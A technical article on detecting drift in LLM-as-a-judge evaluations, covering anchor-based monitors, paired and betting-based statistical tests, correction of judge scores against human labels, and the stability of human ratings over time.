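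### A constant scale or a valid one

A frozen judge keeps the same scale, but its scores may become less valid as the models it grades change. Updating the judge can restore validity, but the new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. In Zhang and Yang's study, for example, the update to Mistral-Small replaced 59% of the shortlisted proposals. An update may also sacrifice comparability without improving accuracy, since Yang and colleagues found that most judge upgrades brought no significant gain.

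Freezing the judge is usually better for comparing two similar releases a few weeks apart, because a judge update could easily change the scores more than the release does. Freezing is harder to justify when the target has improved a lot, for example by halving its error rate, because the judge's original validation is then weak evidence of its accuracy on the outputs it now grades. A team that runs its judge from downloaded weights never has to replace it, so it has the most reason to check the judge regularly against human labels on the target's latest outputs.

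## How can a change in the judge be told apart from a change in the model?

The simplest way is to have the judge rescore a fixed set of outputs, called canaries, from time to time. A shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed, while steady canary scores and falling scores on new outputs suggest that the model being graded has changed. Researchers often call canaries anchors, especially when they come with human labels.

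If a team knows when the judge changed, comparing the anchors' old and new scores once may be enough. Watching for unannounced changes is harder, because a test run daily or weekly will eventually raise a false alarm.

### Scoring the same anchors twice

A paired t-test subtracts each anchor's old score from its new one, averages the differences, and divides the average by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of anchors. A result above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level.

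A shift between two versions of a judge is easier to detect when both mark the same outputs, because marks vary much more between outputs than between versions. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, one judge's marks had a standard deviation of roughly 137 points across essays. Comparing two different batches of 100 essays would give a standard error of about 19 points, as large as the shift between the two Opus versions. When both versions mark the same 100 essays, the standard error is between 5 and 10 points, depending on the update.

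This explains why 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five updates in the audit, while the Opus update needed about 100. The test detected the Opus update 99% of the time with 100 essays, which suggests that the Opus differences had a standard deviation near 47 points, the lowest in the audit. A 19-point shift is then 1.8 standard errors with 20 essays, which is not significant, and 4 standard errors with 100. Each mark in this test was an average of three runs, so 20 essays required 60 calls to each version.

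A team can estimate how many anchors it needs from the smallest shift it cares about:

number of anchors ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / smallest shift)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point shift, the team needs about 43 essays if the standard deviation is 47 points and 212 if it is 104, the highest in the audit. The team won't know the standard deviation for a future update, so it is safer to plan for a high one.

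### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A team that tests weekly at the 5% level should expect false alarms. If the 52 tests in a year were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Tests on accumulating data overlap, so the problem grows more slowly, but it is still serious. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses the term "peeking at p-values" for recalculating a test as data arrive and stopping once the result is significant. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. A single test at the end, with 1,000 pupils in each group, gave a false positive in 5.1% of trials. Testing after every 10 pupils per group gave at least one false positive in 19.5% of trials by the tenth test and in 37.6% by the hundredth.

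If the team can set its schedule in advance, it can use a stricter threshold. Testing 52 times at the 0.1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5%. The paired test would then flag only shifts larger than about 3.4 standard errors. With 100 essays, the Opus shift would still usually exceed that.

If the team wants to check after every output and has no fixed end date, it needs a test that remains valid however often anyone looks. Such tests take longer to detect real effects. In the same simulation, one of them kept false positives to about 2%. When the app had a small effect, this test detected it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group and in 92% by 1,000. An ordinary test planned for 200 pupils per group detected it in 52%.

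### A monitor that bets on the anchors

Li's monitor uses a test of this kind. It watches new outputs and anchors separately, then compares the times of any alarms.

A cheap judge scores every new output on several rubrics from 0 to 1, and a stronger judge scores a random sample of them, 30% in the main experiments. The monitor uses the stronger judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's errors. It raises an alarm if there is enough evidence that quality on some rubric, for some topic, has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level. It tests each topic separately because a decline in one can disappear in the overall average. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never caught a mild decline confined to one topic, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of outputs.

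This alarm cannot identify the cause, because a stricter judge also lowers the scores. That is what the anchors are for. They are outputs with human labels, set aside before monitoring begins. After every few new outputs, the monitor picks one anchor at random and has the strong judge score it again. It then calculates a rescaled gap between the judge and the human label:

g = (judge score − human score + 1) / 2

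The gap, g, is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree. If the judge gives 0.70 and the human gave 0.75, g is 0.475. The baseline, q, is the average gap over all anchors for the judge in use at the start. A judge that has always been too strict causes no alarm, because the baseline already includes its strictness.

The monitor then treats each new gap as the outcome of a bet. The method comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). For each rubric, one imaginary gambler bets that the judge has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient. Both start with one unit of money, their "wealth". After each anchor, the monitor multiplies their wealth by these factors, known as e-values:

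Stricter: 1 + λ(q − g)

More lenient: 1 + λ(g − q)

A stricter judge gives lower scores, which lowers g, makes q − g positive and increases the wealth of the gambler who bet on strictness. The formula implies this, although Li's prose describes the two directions the other way round. The size of the bet, λ, must depend only on earlier anchors. Li makes it larger when earlier gaps have consistently differed from the baseline in one direction, and caps it so that wealth can't become negative. With a baseline of 0.5, the cap is 2.

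If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so each factor averages 1 and no betting strategy can expect a profit. A gambler may still get lucky, but by Ville's inequality, wealth starting at 1 has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) compares this to a gambler with one unit who keeps playing in the hope of winning the casino's entire capital.

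With five rubrics there are ten gamblers, two for each rubric. Li raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100. Each has at most a 1% chance of doing so by luck, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often someone checks it. In general, the threshold is 2R/α, where R is the number of rubrics and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With four rubrics and the same α of 0.1, the threshold is 80.

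Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and an update lowers the judge's scores by 0.08. The rescaled gap falls by half as much, to 0.46. With a bet of 1, each anchor multiplies the wealth of the gambler who bet on strictness by 1.04. Ignoring noise, wealth after n anchors is 1.04ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 118th anchor. If the monitor scores one anchor for every five new outputs, the 118th anchor comes after 590 outputs. With the maximum bet of 2, wealth passes 100 at the 60th anchor, after 300 outputs.

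Noise slows the growth of wealth. Suppose the differences from the baseline alternate between a gain of 0.24 and a loss of 0.16. The average is still 0.04, but with a bet of 1, two anchors multiply wealth by 1.24 × 0.84 = 1.04, compared with 1.08 for two steady gains of 0.04. Wealth would then take about 226 anchors to reach 100.

### Which alarm came first?

When the judge becomes stricter, both alarms can go off, and the alarm for new outputs may go off first. The monitor therefore waits for a set number of outputs, called the guard window, before it attributes the change to the model being graded.

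| Alarm from new outputs | Alarm from anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Earlier, or within the guard window | Judge |
| Yes | Never, or after the guard window | System (the target) |

In one simulated run, the judge became stricter at output 300. The monitor raised an alarm on the anchors at output 735 and on the new outputs at output 1,098, so it attributed the change to the judge. If the alarm on the new outputs had come first, at output 500, a monitor with a window of 50 would have attributed the change to the target model. A window of 300 would have been long enough to include the anchors' alarm at output 735.

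A longer window allows more time for the anchors to show a change in the judge, but it delays every conclusion that the target model has changed. It doesn't raise the 10% limit on false alarms from the anchors, because that limit holds for any length of time.

The rule has a serious drawback when the judge and the product change together. If the judge becomes stricter and the product also gets worse, the verdict is still "judge". Li chose this deliberately, because the alarm on new outputs relies on a judge that is no longer trustworthy. But a team that takes the verdict to mean its product is fine could miss a real regression. To check for one, the team would have to establish a new baseline for the judge and test the product again.

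### How well did it work?

Li tested the monitor on two public datasets of 1,498 items each. HelpSteer2 contains AI assistants' replies rated on five rubrics, and the other dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Li ran each test 60 times with different random draws. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 outputs, with any change occurring at output 300. The main setup used 200 anchors and scored one anchor for every five new outputs.

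One test replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This raised scores slightly on most rubrics, by at most 0.072. The monitor detected the change in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 50 of the 60 summary runs, typically after about 500 to 550 outputs. The HelpSteer2 figure is 97% in a comparison that seems to leave out alarms raised before the change, so two of the 60 detections were probably false alarms.

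The monitor never flagged this change of judge as a change in the target model, but that is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart, because the test on new outputs detects only falling scores and the new judge mostly raised them.

A better test used a stricter scoring prompt, which told the same judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. Average scores fell on every rubric except verbosity in HelpSteer2, by up to 0.15 in HelpSteer2 and up to 0.23 on the summaries. Li also tested an artificial drop of 0.25. The table gives the number of correct "judge" verdicts in 120 runs. "Judge" counts as correct even in the half of the runs where the target also got worse.

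| Change and setup | Guard window | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, 200 anchors, one per 5 outputs | 50 | 91 | 115 |
| Same | 150 | 102 | 119 |
| Same | 300 | 110 | 120 |
| Artificial drop, 200 anchors, one per 5 outputs | 50 | 120 | 114 |
| Artificial drop, 50 anchors, one per 20 outputs | 50 | 22 | 8 |

(The paper gives the perfect result on summaries as 240 out of 240, but its own table has two groups of 60 runs.)

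With the smaller set of anchors, scored less often, the monitor wrongly attributed the judge's change to the target in all the remaining runs (98 of 120 on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on the summaries). The monitor detected a change, but the anchors typically triggered an alarm 420 to 440 outputs after it, when the new outputs had already triggered theirs. With more frequent anchors, the anchor alarm came after 120 to 140 outputs. A team that samples more new outputs to catch regressions sooner therefore also needs to score anchors more often, or it will attribute more of the judge's changes to its product.

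A larger change in the judge is easier to attribute correctly because the anchor scores shift sooner. This probably explains why the stricter prompt caused fewer mistakes on the summaries, where it lowered scores more. Detecting small changes requires many anchors. With 50 anchors scored once per 20 outputs, the monitor detected the switch to Flash in only 7% of runs on each dataset.

The monitor was less reliable at finding regressions in the target. When the judge was unchanged and the target got worse on one topic, the monitor detected the decline in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 summary runs. In HelpSteer2, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across combinations of topic and rubric, and was close to zero for verbosity and complexity. The cheap judge is particularly poor at grading verbosity. A verdict of "none" is therefore not good evidence that the target has not regressed.

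### Betting against ordinary tests

Li ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first, which Li calls the industry default, runs a z-test at the 5% level after every anchor to compare recent scores with the baseline. The second, Page–Hinkley, is a standard method that adds up deviations from the baseline until they exceed a threshold, which Li set using 60 separate streams in which nothing changed. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2 first and for the summaries second.

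| Method | False alarms with no change | Detected switch to Flash | Detected stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The repeated z-test is nearly useless here because it would raise an alarm on most streams whether or not the judge had changed. It is also an easy method to beat, and Li didn't test a weekly paired comparison with a stricter threshold, which many teams would find simpler to run.

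When the time of an update is known, a paired test would probably need fewer anchors than the betting test. The switch to Flash raised HelpSteer2 verbosity scores by an average of 0.072 and left 63% of them unchanged. If the other scores each moved by one step of 0.25, the average shift across 60 anchors would be about four standard errors. The betting test typically needed about 100 anchors to detect the same switch. However, this comparison favors the paired test because it uses the time of the change, which the betting test does not.

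The betting test is also noisier than it needs to be. It compares one randomly chosen anchor with the average of all of them, so the change in wealth depends partly on which anchor is drawn. Using the original judge's score for that anchor in place of the human label would remove most of this noise and still detect a change. The human labels can instead show whether the change brought the judge closer to people's ratings.

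### What the simulations leave out

Li scored every item once with each version of the judge and drew the streams for all of these results from those stored scores. The 60 runs are therefore 60 shuffles of the same data, not 60 different judge updates, so detecting the change in all 60 doesn't mean that the monitor would catch nearly every update of similar size.

The switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, which Li describes as a silent version bump, also moved the judge from Google's larger Pro line to its smaller Flash line. An update within one line might affect scores differently. On correctness in HelpSteer2, the new judge was stricter by 0.008, which is close to no change but contradicts the paper's statement that it was more lenient on every rubric.

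The simulated judge also had no test–retest noise. Unless the judge was changed, it always returned the same stored score for an anchor, so the baseline was exact. A real team would measure the baseline with a noisy judge and get it slightly wrong. Over a long enough period, that error could cause the bets to signal judge drift when there was none, even though the guarantee seems to rule out such false alarms. Scoring all the anchors several times at the start would reduce this risk.

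Every simulated change came fairly early, after about 60 anchors. In real use, a judge might run for months before an update. Wealth tends to shrink before the judge changes, because a percentage gain doesn't make up for an equal percentage loss, so a gambler may have much less than one unit left when the change comes. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops related methods for changes that can come at any time. These methods limit how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one, which may suit a monitor that runs for years.

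Li estimates that the monitor's main setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. That is roughly $1 per 1,000 outputs, including about 31 cents for the anchor calls. With the 300-output window that gave the best results, the cost is between 63% and 73%, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. A version with fewer strong-judge calls costs 21% but misses most regressions. These figures exclude the cost of human labels.

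### Do the anchors represent current outputs?

The argument for using anchors is simple. An anchor's gap depends on a stored output, a stored human label and the current judge. A change in the target can't affect any of these, so a lasting change in the average gap must come from the judge. This holds even if the anchors are a poor sample of what the product now produces. (If human standards have changed since people labelled the anchors, the judge's original gap may no longer be the right one to preserve, but the stored labels still can't cause an alarm.)

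Even if the anchors' average score stays the same, the judge may have changed how it grades current outputs. To rule that out, a team has to assume that an update to the judge would affect its grades for the anchors and the current outputs in much the same way.

Zhang and Yang's results show that this assumption can fail even when both sets contain the same kind of work. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on their 48 anchors and by 0.73 on the larger pool of research proposals. The two versions put 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool on opposite sides of a cut-off. Part of the gap between 0.45 and 0.73 may come from the scaling if, as in their main comparisons, each shift is measured relative to the spread of scores in its own set. The anchors deliberately included clean and flawed proposals, which probably widened the spread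 of their scores and would make the same shift look smaller. Even so, a team that used the anchors to predict how many decisions would change would have predicted far too few.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out, as when the new Gemma became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Li's monitor could miss such an update because it uses the average gap for each rubric. Plotting the change for each anchor, or testing weak and strong anchors separately, would make these changes easier to spot.

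The same problem arises if an update affects only one topic, such as code. Li pools the anchors from all topics because splitting them would make the monitor slower. With six topics and five rubrics, the threshold would rise from 100 to 600. In the earlier example, where wealth grew by 4% per anchor, an alarm would take 164 anchors instead of 118, and each topic would receive only about a sixth of the anchors. A paired test after a known update avoids some of this delay, since the team can choose how many anchors to score from each topic.

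Old anchors are least informative about a new target with an unfamiliar style. For example, if the target is related to the new judge, the judge may favour its outputs in a way that the old anchors can't reveal. Adding recent outputs to the anchor set helps, as long as the team keeps some of the old ones so that it can still compare scores over time.

The team also needs human labels on some current outputs, since even an unchanged judge can become less accurate. Kleinkop and colleagues average the judge's error over the most recent human-labelled conversations and revise its prompt when the average exceeds a limit. A rise in error could come from a changed judge or from conversations that are harder to grade. If the anchors' scores haven't moved, harder conversations are the more likely cause, and going back to an earlier version of the judge probably won't help.

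## How is a judge calibrated to human labels over time, and do the labels hold still?

A team calibrates a judge by comparing its scores with human labels on a sample of outputs, then using the difference to correct its scores on everything else. If the judge changes, the team can calibrate the new one on outputs that people have already labelled. If the model being graded changes, the old labels may be a poor guide, and people have to label some of its new outputs. Human labels can also shift. In one experiment, 63 researchers each rated a research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, and the two ratings agreed only moderately.

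### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose a judge reads a chatbot's replies and flags the ones it classes as failures. Its sensitivity (se) is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity (sp) is the share of good replies that it passes. If p is the true failure rate, the judge will flag this share of all replies:

q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms. The team knows q and wants p, so it rearranges the equation:

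p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The invented example below applies it to two versions of a judge. The true failure rate is 10% throughout, and the percentages in the lower rows are shares of all replies.

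| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Real failures flagged | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Good replies flagged | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Failure rate on the dashboard | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| Corrected with the judge's own rates | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected with the other judge's rates | 3.1% | 17.3% |

The dashboard rises from 12.5% to 18% although the chatbot hasn't changed. Correcting each reading with the sensitivity and specificity of the judge version that produced it gives 10% both times. If the team keeps using the old judge's rates after the update, it will report 17.3%, which is barely better than the uncorrected 18%.

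The new judge isn't obviously worse, since its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than the old judge's. But nine in ten replies are good, so wrongly flagging an extra 5% of them raises the dashboard's failure rate more than catching an extra 10% of the real failures does.

To measure the new rates, a team can run the new judge on the outputs that already have human labels, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. At the price per call that Li reported, this would cost about 32 cents for 200 outputs.

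The number of human labels limits the correction's precision. A random sample of 200 replies would contain about 20 failures, so the standard error would be about 9 points for the old judge's measured sensitivity and under 2 points for its specificity. But errors in specificity matter more when failures are rare. Measuring specificity as 97% instead of 95% would change the corrected failure rate from 10% to 12.3%, while measuring sensitivity as 90% instead of 80% would change it only to 8.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate calibration labels that narrows it.

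Statisticians call the denominator, se + sp − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction works only if J is above 0, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes. The correction divides any error in q by J, so when J is 0.2, an error of one point becomes five points. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge grading AI agents that handle transactions found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge that weak flags nothing, the team needs human labels to put any limit on the true failure rate.

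### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them go further. Suppose people label a random 200 of this month's replies and find that 11% are failures. The judge flags 14% of the same 200, but only 12.5% of all the month's replies. The sample probably contains slightly more failures than usual, so the human figure is a little high. The basic method subtracts the whole difference:

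11% + (12.5% − 14%) = 9.5%

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight, λ, because part of that difference comes from the judge's mistakes. Fiedler's formula puts the best weight for the old judge in the table at about 0.62, which gives 10.1%. For a judge that guesses, the weight is 0 and the result is the estimate from the human labels alone. A poor judge does little harm to the PPI++ estimate, but it makes the Rogan–Gladen correction unstable.

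Using a judge saves a modest amount of human work. Under the limit that Dorner and colleagues derived, 200 human labels with the old judge could be about as informative as 370 without a judge. With the new judge, 200 labels could be only as informative as about 330, because its verdicts include more false alarms.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of this method assume a sampling rule that doesn't depend on earlier results. A team breaks that assumption when it chooses items to label because earlier results looked odd.

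### What a correction assumes about later data

Both methods can fail if a team estimates a correction once and keeps using it, but in different circumstances. Suppose the chatbot's failure rate triples to 30%, while the old judge still catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of good replies. The judge will flag 27.5% of replies, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 30%. PPI++ with last month's labels gives about 19%, even if the labelled sample was typical of last month's replies, because the method assumes that the labelled replies represent the current ones.

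The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the target starts making a different kind of error. In the earlier example, the target's wrong answers became more plausible, and the judge went from rejecting 68% of them to rejecting 17%. Half of the target's answers were wrong both before and after the change, but the share of all answers that the judge flagged fell from 39% to 13.5%. Using the judge's old error rates, the correction turns these figures into 50% and 6%. The target therefore appears to have eliminated most of its errors, and the corrected 6% is further from the true 50% than the raw 13.5% is.

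Fiedler found a real example by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's biology answers (J of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09). The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy lead in percentage points.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
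| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and sharing one set of rates made the error much larger. The 95% interval for the shared-r estimate ran from −49 to −19, so a team would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. Separate rates avoided that false confidence, but their interval (−64 to +53) was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

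These were two different models, but a new version of the same product could also make errors that are harder or easier for the judge to catch. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ. Similar values don't prove that a shared correction is safe. In maths, the difference in J wasn't statistically significant, yet the shared correction still produced a confident estimate that Gemma was behind when the two models were nearly tied.

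Teams often have to assume, without testing it, that a judge's measured error rates carry over to new data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a paper were similar. The researchers measured its sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) on 164 pairs and used these rates to correct its results on 65,704. Some of the 65,704 pairs came from two human reviewers, a combination absent from the calibration set. The researchers call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

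### Correcting numerical scores

The simplest correction for scores on a scale is a mean offset, which adds the same number of points to every judge score so that the judge's average on the anchors matches the human average. A linear mapping can also stretch or squeeze the scale. An equipercentile mapping replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. If 30% of the judge's anchor scores are at or below 500, and 30% of the human scores are at or below 620, a judge score of 500 becomes 620.

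Sunkavalli tried all three corrections on the Portuguese essays. He fitted each one on 100 anchors and tested it on 400 other essays, repeating this over 200 random splits. In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square difference from the human mark, averaged over the judges. The other columns show shares of all essays, for Nova Lite only, with a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Typical error (points out of 1,000) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
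|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10 anchors. A mean offset cut the error to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More anchors would hardly help, because most of the remaining error is disagreement about particular essays. The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.52 with the human marks, which had a standard deviation of about 180 points. Even the best straight-line fit would leave an error of about 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or 154 points.

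Sunkavalli blames overfitting for the poor result of the equipercentile mapping, but a bigger reason is probably that the method is designed to give the judge's marks the same spread as the human marks. At a correlation of 0.52, any mapping that does this leaves an error of roughly 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or 176 points, however many anchors the team has. A least-squares line has a smaller error because it pulls uncertain marks towards the average.

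This also helps explain why Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, reached a more favourable verdict on equipercentile mapping. They ranked a version of it first among 17 methods on five datasets with five-point scales. They based the ranking on how well each method reproduced both individual human scores and their overall distribution. Equipercentile mapping did best on the distribution. Its typical error on individual scores was 0.53 points, compared with 0.52 for the best method and about 0.77 with no correction.

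The right method therefore depends on what the team wants to know. After a mean offset, Nova Lite wrongly passed 16% of essays and wrongly failed 10%, so its pass rate was six points too high. With the equipercentile mapping, the two kinds of error balanced and the pass rate was about right, but slightly more essays got the wrong result (28% instead of 26%). Neither method is accurate enough to decide who passes, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unassisted.

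A mean offset is usually enough for tracking an average. Sunkavalli simulated a group of students whose writing stayed the same while the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Without correction, their average mark fell by 133 points. With a separate offset for each version, estimated from 100 anchors, the apparent change averaged −0.1 points over many simulations. The error for a single school would usually be larger, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the school could easily mistake a 10-point error for a real change. Halving the error would take about four times as many anchors.

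The graded work also has to be fairly uniform for a correction to succeed. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, ten times as many labels reduced the methods' error by only 4.3%, but the choice of dataset made a large difference. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric. A team with several rubrics should fit a correction for each one. None of the corrections improved the ranking of outputs, which fits the earlier finding that a formula based on old scores can't restore a changed order.

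### Does agreement last from one round to the next?

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared three judges with human experts in two independent rounds of human evaluation. The judges used a scale from 0 to 3 to score 13 models' answers to Chinese university exam questions. The last column shows the average absolute change in a judge's kappa with the experts on a single model's answers.

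| Judge | Average kappa, round 1 | Average kappa, round 2 | Typical change for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Doubao | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Gemini | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o's agreement was high and steady. Gemini's average fell by 0.09, but its agreement changed much more on individual models. Its kappa dropped from 0.63 to 0.15 on DeepSeek-V3's answers and rose from 0.19 to 0.68 on Claude Sonnet 4's. Even GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.68 on answers from Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode. A team that checked a judge on one target model in the first round could have been badly wrong about its agreement in the second.

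Kappa depends on the human scores as much as on the judge's, so noise or a shift in the human raters could have produced these changes even if the judges didn't drift.

### When people rate the same idea twice

To test how steady expert ratings are, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each round had six ideas from a language model and one written by a person, which served as the control. Each researcher had a different control, taken from a recent paper close to their field, and rated the same one in both rounds. The researchers didn't know that an idea would be repeated.

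The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two ratings of the control was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.76. An ICC of 1 means repeated ratings match exactly, and a value near 0 means they are almost unrelated. On the 0–10 scale, a change in one person's rating had to reach about 4.4 points to be clearly more than noise.

The control's average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise was not statistically significant. The study also found no significant change in how much weight people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity. The title's claim that judgment drifts is therefore stronger than the evidence, which shows a lot of noise and perhaps a small shift.

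Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language-model judge to the first-round ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but after they subtracted each person's change on the control, the difference was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappeared after they corrected for drift. But the interval includes a gain of 0.29, so the improvement may have been entirely real. The correction relied on one control per person, and ratings of that control typically moved by a couple of points for no clear reason.

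Other numbers in the study suggest that standards may not have changed at all. On average, 2.78 of each person's six machine-written ideas happened to appear in both rounds, so these could have served as extra controls. Scores rose by 0.57 points for the ideas that appeared in only one round and by 0.29 for the full sets. If the full-set average simply weights each group by its number of ideas, scores for the repeated ideas barely changed. This rough calculation suggests that the rise in the control was due to chance or specific to ideas written by people.

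### Noise, new standards or new raters?

Adding raters reduces noise in human labels, just as running a judge several times reduces noise in its grades. If three people label each reply, and each is wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Averaging across raters doesn't remove a change in standards if the raters all move in the same direction, as they do here. A team can check for such a change by mixing some old outputs in with the new ones as unmarked controls and having the same people label them again. It should use many controls, because with one for each of 63 people, a shift of less than about 0.8 points out of 10 would often have gone unnoticed.

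New raters may be stricter or more lenient than the people they replace, even if nobody's standards have changed. The remedy is to have both groups label some of the same outputs before the old raters leave. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* found that the choice of annotator would affect a correction on some measures but make little difference on others.

Sometimes a team changes its standards on purpose. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. Weekly reviews found explanations that met every requirement but still read oddly. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines that both the human raters and the judges follow. The failure rate may then jump because both have become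 stricter, even if they agree with each other as often as before. A team can measure the jump by having people label the same outputs under the old and new guidelines.

Stable labels can also be consistently wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that sensitivity and specificity measured against human labels describe agreement with the labeller, not with the truth. Suppose a judge is perfect and the true failure rate is 10%, but the human raters miss 10% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of good replies. Measured against their labels, the judge has a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 99%. Using these figures to correct the judge's failure rate changes it from an accurate 10% to the raters' 13.5%. A team that knows its raters' error rates can undo this if the raters' mistakes are independent of the judge's, which is often doubtful because a confusing reply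 may well mislead both.

### Which outputs to label, and how often

Netflix labelled about 300 explanations a week during its tests. Each sample had fixed shares of explanations that the judge had accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected. It was weighted towards newer titles, where problems were most likely to appear first. At least three people labelled each explanation, and Netflix used the majority label. The system raises an alert if the judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

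Because the limit depends on how much the raters differ, a difficult week doesn't automatically count against the judge. But the limit also drops if the raters become careless, and a standard deviation based on as few as three people is very noisy. The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the procedure for retuning it has never been used live.

Using the judge's verdict to choose which outputs people label is efficient, but the team has to weight the results. Take the old judge from the first example, which flags 1,250 of 10,000 replies. If people label 150 flagged replies and 150 passed ones, they will find about 96 failures in the first group and three or four in the second. Counting these directly gives a sensitivity of 97%, which is too high because the sample contains too few of the failures that the judge missed. Scaling each group up to its full size gives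 about 800 flagged failures and 200 missed ones, and so the correct sensitivity of 80% and failure rate of 10%. The standard error of the failure rate is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 300 replies chosen at random.

A team that did this every month would usually notice a rise in failures from 10% to 15%, but not one from 10% to 12%. To detect the smaller rise, it would have to label more replies or wait and combine several months of labels.

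These studies don't point to one best interval for relabelling. It makes more sense to do most of the relabelling when there is a known change, and to label a small sample regularly in case something has changed unnoticed.

| What has changed | What to do | New human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Run it on the labelled outputs and recalculate the correction | Only if the set is out of date |
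| The target | Label a sample of its new outputs | Yes |
| The guidelines | Relabel some old outputs under the new guidelines | Yes |
| The raters | Have old and new raters label the same outputs | Yes |
| Nothing known | Label a small sample of current outputs | Yes |

For numerical scores, 100 to 200 labels per rubric should capture most of the benefit. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping at 200 labels left the error 5% to 6% above the same method's lowest error at any point, and stopping at 100 left it about 9% above. Estimating failure rates can take more labels when failures are rare.

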